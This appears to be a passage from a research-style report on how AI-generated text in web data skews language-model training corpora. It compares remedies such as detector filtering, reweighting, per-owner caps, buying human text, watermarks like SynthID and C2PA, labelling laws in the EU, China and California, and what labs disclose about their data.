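| Removing detected AI text | Chatbot style and publishers' skew | AI text that detectors miss | Lost human writing |
| Using older text | Nearly all AI text | Older human marketing and errors | No recent knowledge |
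| Reweighting | Overrepresented traits | Gaps where nobody published anything | Needs unselected or human samples |
| Capping pages per owner | Influence of mass producers | Habits that many owners share | Loses pages from large, useful sites |
| Buying human text | AI share of the corpus | The sellers' own biases | High price per word |
| Balancing preferences | Narrowing to one kind of output | Errors that every preference allows | Someone has to set the shares |
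| Checking facts or code | False claims and faulty programs | Tone and style | Slow, and many claims are hard to check |

### Removing AI text

Removing AI text is the simplest correction, but detectors miss a good deal of it. Suppose 330 of 1,000 English pages contain AI text, and a detector catches 72% of them but wrongly flags 4.5% of human pages. Removing the flagged pages eliminates about 238 AI pages and 30 human ones. About 13% of the remaining pages then contain AI text, down from 33%.

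The AI pages that remain after detectors filter the data also differ from those removed. A disproportionate share probably comes from newer models, whose text many detectors recognise less well. Filtering therefore selects among AI pages again, favouring text that the detector can't easily distinguish from human writing.

Removing pages that a detector flags as AI-generated would delete more human writing from some groups than from others. At the error rates that Visokay and colleagues measured for the open Pangram detector, it would delete more than a quarter of human-written pages that mix English with another language, about six times the share for English-only pages. Pangram raised fewer false alarms than the Binoculars detector on .gov and .edu sites but more on .com sites, so switching from Binoculars to Pangram would move some of the losses from public institutions to businesses.

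Filtering with AI detectors may also remove more human text by people writing in a second language. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues found that seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, more than half of a set of English essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated. Newer detectors may do better, but a lab should check them for this bias before using them to delete millions of pages.

Formulaic writing can also be mistaken for AI output. He and Govindan examined the 20 sites from 2014 that their system wrongly labelled as AI-dominated. Main causes included much-copied texts, such as the Bible, and standard wording, such as disclaimers, that the extraction software had failed to remove.

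Older quality filters can have the opposite bias to AI-text detectors. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes CCNet, a corpus filtered with small models trained on Wikipedia. Such a filter keeps text predictable to those models, while the detector Binoculars flags text unusually predictable to its own models. A developer who uses both could lose slang and dialect to the quality filter and formulaic human prose to the detector.

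In *What Are They Filtering Out*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the methods they found for filtering harmful content. The filters reduced harmful content but also left groups that are vulnerable to discrimination even less represented in the data. Checking which groups a filter removes from a corpus would also work for AI detectors, which the study didn't cover.

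Removing all AI text could also waste useful material. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* found that the best share of rephrased web text in a training mixture tends to be around 30%, and that such text did no harm at foreseeable scales, but mixtures with AI-written textbooks showed signs of model collapse. A developer can still remove the AI text it finds on the web and generate its own, which weakens the case for keeping publishers' pages.

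### Using older text or buying new text

Web pages that Common Crawl saved before 2022 contain almost no text from capable language models. The snapshot date is more reliable than the date on the page, because publishers can backdate their articles. But a model trained only on old snapshots would know nothing about recent laws, products or programming tools. Labs could compromise by using old pages for subjects that change slowly and recent pages for the rest, though the training data on fast-changing subjects would then have the highest share of AI text.

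Anyone can download Common Crawl's old snapshots, but private collections of older writing give their owners an advantage. Harvard JOLT's *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data* treats access to such data as a legal question.

Buying new human text works best in small amounts. Marketers told Ahrefs that a blog post written without AI cost $611 on average. A million posts at that price would cost $611 million and, at 1,000 tokens each, provide a billion tokens, or 0.1% of a one-trillion-token corpus. Licensing existing archives should be much cheaper per word. Paying for text also doesn't guarantee that a human wrote it because, as He and Govindan note, researchers have found growing amounts of AI text in paid online piecework.

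People may also refuse to sell their work. *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data* (2024) studied photographers on the website Unsplash, which had released some of their pictures as a dataset. Photographers with a picture in the dataset were substantially more likely to join Unsplash+, which pays contributors and bars AI training on their work. A lab that takes human work without paying for it may therefore have less of it available later.

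### Reweighting AI text

A lab can give suspected AI text less weight in training instead of deleting it. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos tested this on two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025). They fine-tuned each model on Wikipedia passages, had it write new endings for them, and trained the next version on a mixture of human and AI text. They continued for nine generations after the first model.

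A detector estimated the probability q that each text was AI-written, and the team then drew training texts with chances proportional to

(1 − q)ᵇ

where b is at least 1 and corrects for the detector's tendency to label too much text as AI. No text could appear more than ten times. The detector was far from perfect, with 86% accuracy on a test with unfamiliar subjects and an unfamiliar model.

The models got steadily worse without reweighting but didn't collapse with it. When half the pool was human text, models trained with reweighting did better than models trained only on the human half, possibly in part because they trained on more text. Reweighting lowered the final perplexity on real Wikipedia text by about 26% in one of the 12 settings and by 1% to 7% in the others, compared with no reweighting. In three settings, however, the models' writing became less similar to human text.

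This method reduces the influence of all AI text, whether or not publishers favoured it. Weighting by 1/w(x) corrects only for publishers' choices, so in the product-description example it would reduce gushing from 30% to the chatbot's usual 10%, but not to the human rate of 5%.

To get to 5%, a lab could compare published AI text directly with human text. *RAG-VisualRec* (2025) did something similar for a recommendation system. It trained a classifier to distinguish human plot descriptions from AI ones, then used the classifier's odds to give more weight to AI descriptions that more closely resembled human ones. It set upper and lower limits on the weights to keep them stable.

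The evidence is stronger for images. Grover and colleagues weighted each picture from two image models by how closely it resembled real photographs. This reduced the gap between the models' pictures and real ones by about 23% for one model and 13% for the other, averaged over several quality measures.

### Capping pages per owner

A cap limits how much any one publisher can contribute. The owner of the 18 recipe and lifestyle sites posted over 290,000 articles. A cap of 1,000 pages per site would leave 18,000 of them, while a cap of 1,000 per owner would leave 1,000.

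Capping the number of posts per account could remove a lot of AI text while affecting few people. *Synthetic Politics* (2025) found that about 3% of the X users who shared AI-generated text posted 80% of it, and about 10% of those who shared AI images posted 80% of them. If 30 of 1,000 accounts post 8,000 of 10,000 AI texts, and the other 970 post about two each, a cap of 20 per account leaves 600 texts from the heavy posters and 2,000 from everyone else. The heavy posters' share falls from 80% to 23%.

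Finding out who owns which sites is difficult. Advertising IDs link some sites, but a lab would have to read them from the page's code before its extraction software discards it. Shared software is weaker evidence of common ownership. A study by He and Govindan found 270 groups of AI-dominated sites with identical software, covering about 11% of such sites, but 93 of these groups used the same software as sites that were not AI-dominated. An owner can also avoid a cap by opening more accounts.

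A cap per website also needs exceptions for sites like Wikipedia and arXiv, which each publish the work of many thousands of people. An ordinary cap would remove most of that work.

### Balancing preferences and checking claims

A lab that scores pages with a single quality classifier favours whatever that classifier rates highly. It could instead fill one part of the corpus with pages that score well for accuracy, another with vivid writing and another with original ideas. Falahati and colleagues note that the size of each part can reflect how many people prefer that quality or can be a deliberate policy choice.

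In their simplest case, each preference values only its own favourites. If a share q of selections follows one preference, its favourites settle at a share a of the output that maximises

q × log a + (1 − q) × log(1 − a)

The maximum is at a = q. Economists call this a weighted Nash bargaining solution, a compromise weighted by each side's influence. But a minority preference can still lose nearly everything in practice, as the same team's image experiments showed.

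Text can still be false after developers balance preferences and apply ordinary quality filters. Zhang and colleagues found a nonsensical crawler-trap page in FineWeb that the corpus's language filter had scored as English with 98.5% confidence. They conclude that developers need to check whether content is correct or where it came from.

Prose is harder to check than code because a claim may be vague or depend on sources that contain errors. A lab could focus its checks on subjects where mistakes do the most harm, such as medicine, and on publishers with thousands of pages, where it can check a sample and decide how to treat all of them.

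Adding text to training data may work better than removing it. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, adding stories of well-behaved AI reduced misaligned answers much more than removing text about AI did. A lab might counter promotional web text in the same way, by adding calm, accurate product descriptions, though it would then be replacing publishers' preferences with its own.

### Watermarks and signed metadata

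Laboratories would need detectors less if AI output carried a record of its origin. Google's SynthID puts hidden watermarks in text, images, audio and video. For text, it makes a small change to how the model picks each token. In simplified form:

1. The model draws two candidate tokens at their normal probabilities.
2. A secret key and the preceding tokens give each candidate a random-looking score of 0 or 1.
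3. The model writes the candidate with the higher score.
4. Later, someone with the key recalculates the scores and checks whether there are more 1s than chance would produce.

If the two candidates always differ, 75% of the tokens in watermarked text score 1, compared with 50% in other text. In a 200-token passage, about 150 tokens would score 1 with the watermark and about 100 without it, and chance alone would rarely produce more than 120. When the model is nearly certain of the next token, both candidates are usually the same and the watermark has no effect, so short factual answers are hard to mark. Translation or heavy rewording can also erase the watermark.

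A watermark doesn't depend on a recognisable style, so it could identify text from new models that ordinary detectors miss. But a developer can detect a watermark only if it has the key or access to a detection service, and people can run many open models without any watermark.

C2PA, a standard from a coalition that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, attaches a signed record to a file. The record can name the program that made an image and list later edits, and the signature shows whether someone has altered the record. Anyone can remove the record, and a screenshot doesn't include it, so a missing record doesn't show that a person made the image. A developer also has to read the record before resizing or converting the file, since either step can delete it.

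*Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) lists nine platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, that say they automatically label output from their built-in AI tools. This labelling can miss content made with other companies' tools, and a crawler that saves only the picture or text will lose the labels.

### Labelling laws

The EU, China and California have all passed labelling laws:

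| Place | Start date | Main duty | Covers text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1 September 2025 | Visible labels, and hidden ones in files | Yes |
| EU, new AI systems | 2 August 2026 | Machine-readable marks | Yes |
| EU, older AI systems | 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marks | Yes |
| California, large AI providers | 2 August 2026 | Hidden marks and a free detection tool | No |
| California, large platforms | 1 January 2027 | Showing users the origin data in files | No |

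Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that a recent amendment to the EU's AI Act postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 but left the substance of the transparency duties unchanged. According to the law firm Cobalt, companies don't have to mark content that was in circulation before 2 August 2026, although the European Commission recommends doing so where technically feasible. Most AI text in existing crawls will therefore stay unmarked.

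Publishers in the EU also have to tell readers when they publish deepfakes or AI text on matters of public interest. A plumber's page about blocked drains probably wouldn't need a notice. Usercentrics, which sells privacy software, notes an exemption for AI-assisted content that a person reviews before publication. The AI provider must still mark the output in those cases. A company that breaks the transparency rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

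China's rules require AI services to put identifying information in a file's metadata, including the provider's name or code. Platforms must check for this information and label the content as AI-generated if they find it, or as suspected AI content if they find only other traces of AI generation. Services may leave out the visible label when a user asks, but they must keep a record of the request.

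California's AI Transparency Act applies to providers with more than a million monthly users and covers images, video and audio. It requires a hidden mark that identifies the provider, the system and its version, and the time of creation, where technically feasible. The mark would help a lab identify the model that made a picture, but it would not help the lab find out which pictures the model's users had rejected.

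These laws will probably help most with identifying AI pages from honest publishers. If a clinic keeps the marks on its AI pages while a spammer removes them, deleting marked pages would raise the spammer's share of the remaining AI text. A lab could avoid this by using marked pages to test and improve its detectors, and treating marked and unmarked AI pages alike.

### What laboratories disclose

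Developers often disclose the synthetic text they generate for training. Hugging Face lists recent models whose papers report using it, including NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Microsoft's Phi-4. Developers are much less open about the AI text in the web pages they collect. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* calls the origins of pretraining data "complex, layered, and opaque".

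Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 listed the model's training sources as public web pages, data from third parties and contractors, data from users who had agreed to its use, and text that Anthropic had generated. It did not estimate how much of the web text came from AI. DeepSeek acknowledged that V3's training data included answers from OpenAI models, but it did not give their share either.

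Disclosure laws in the EU and California also don't require developers to run AI detectors on the web pages they train on. The EU requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and the template for it covers synthetic data that the developer made or commissioned. Since January 2026, California has required developers to state whether they used synthetic data generation.

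Meituan has been more specific about AI images, but its *LongCat-Image Technical Report* doesn't give its detector's error rates or the number of images the company removed. Those figures, along with the estimated AI share before and after filtering, would let outsiders judge how much published AI output a model had learned from.
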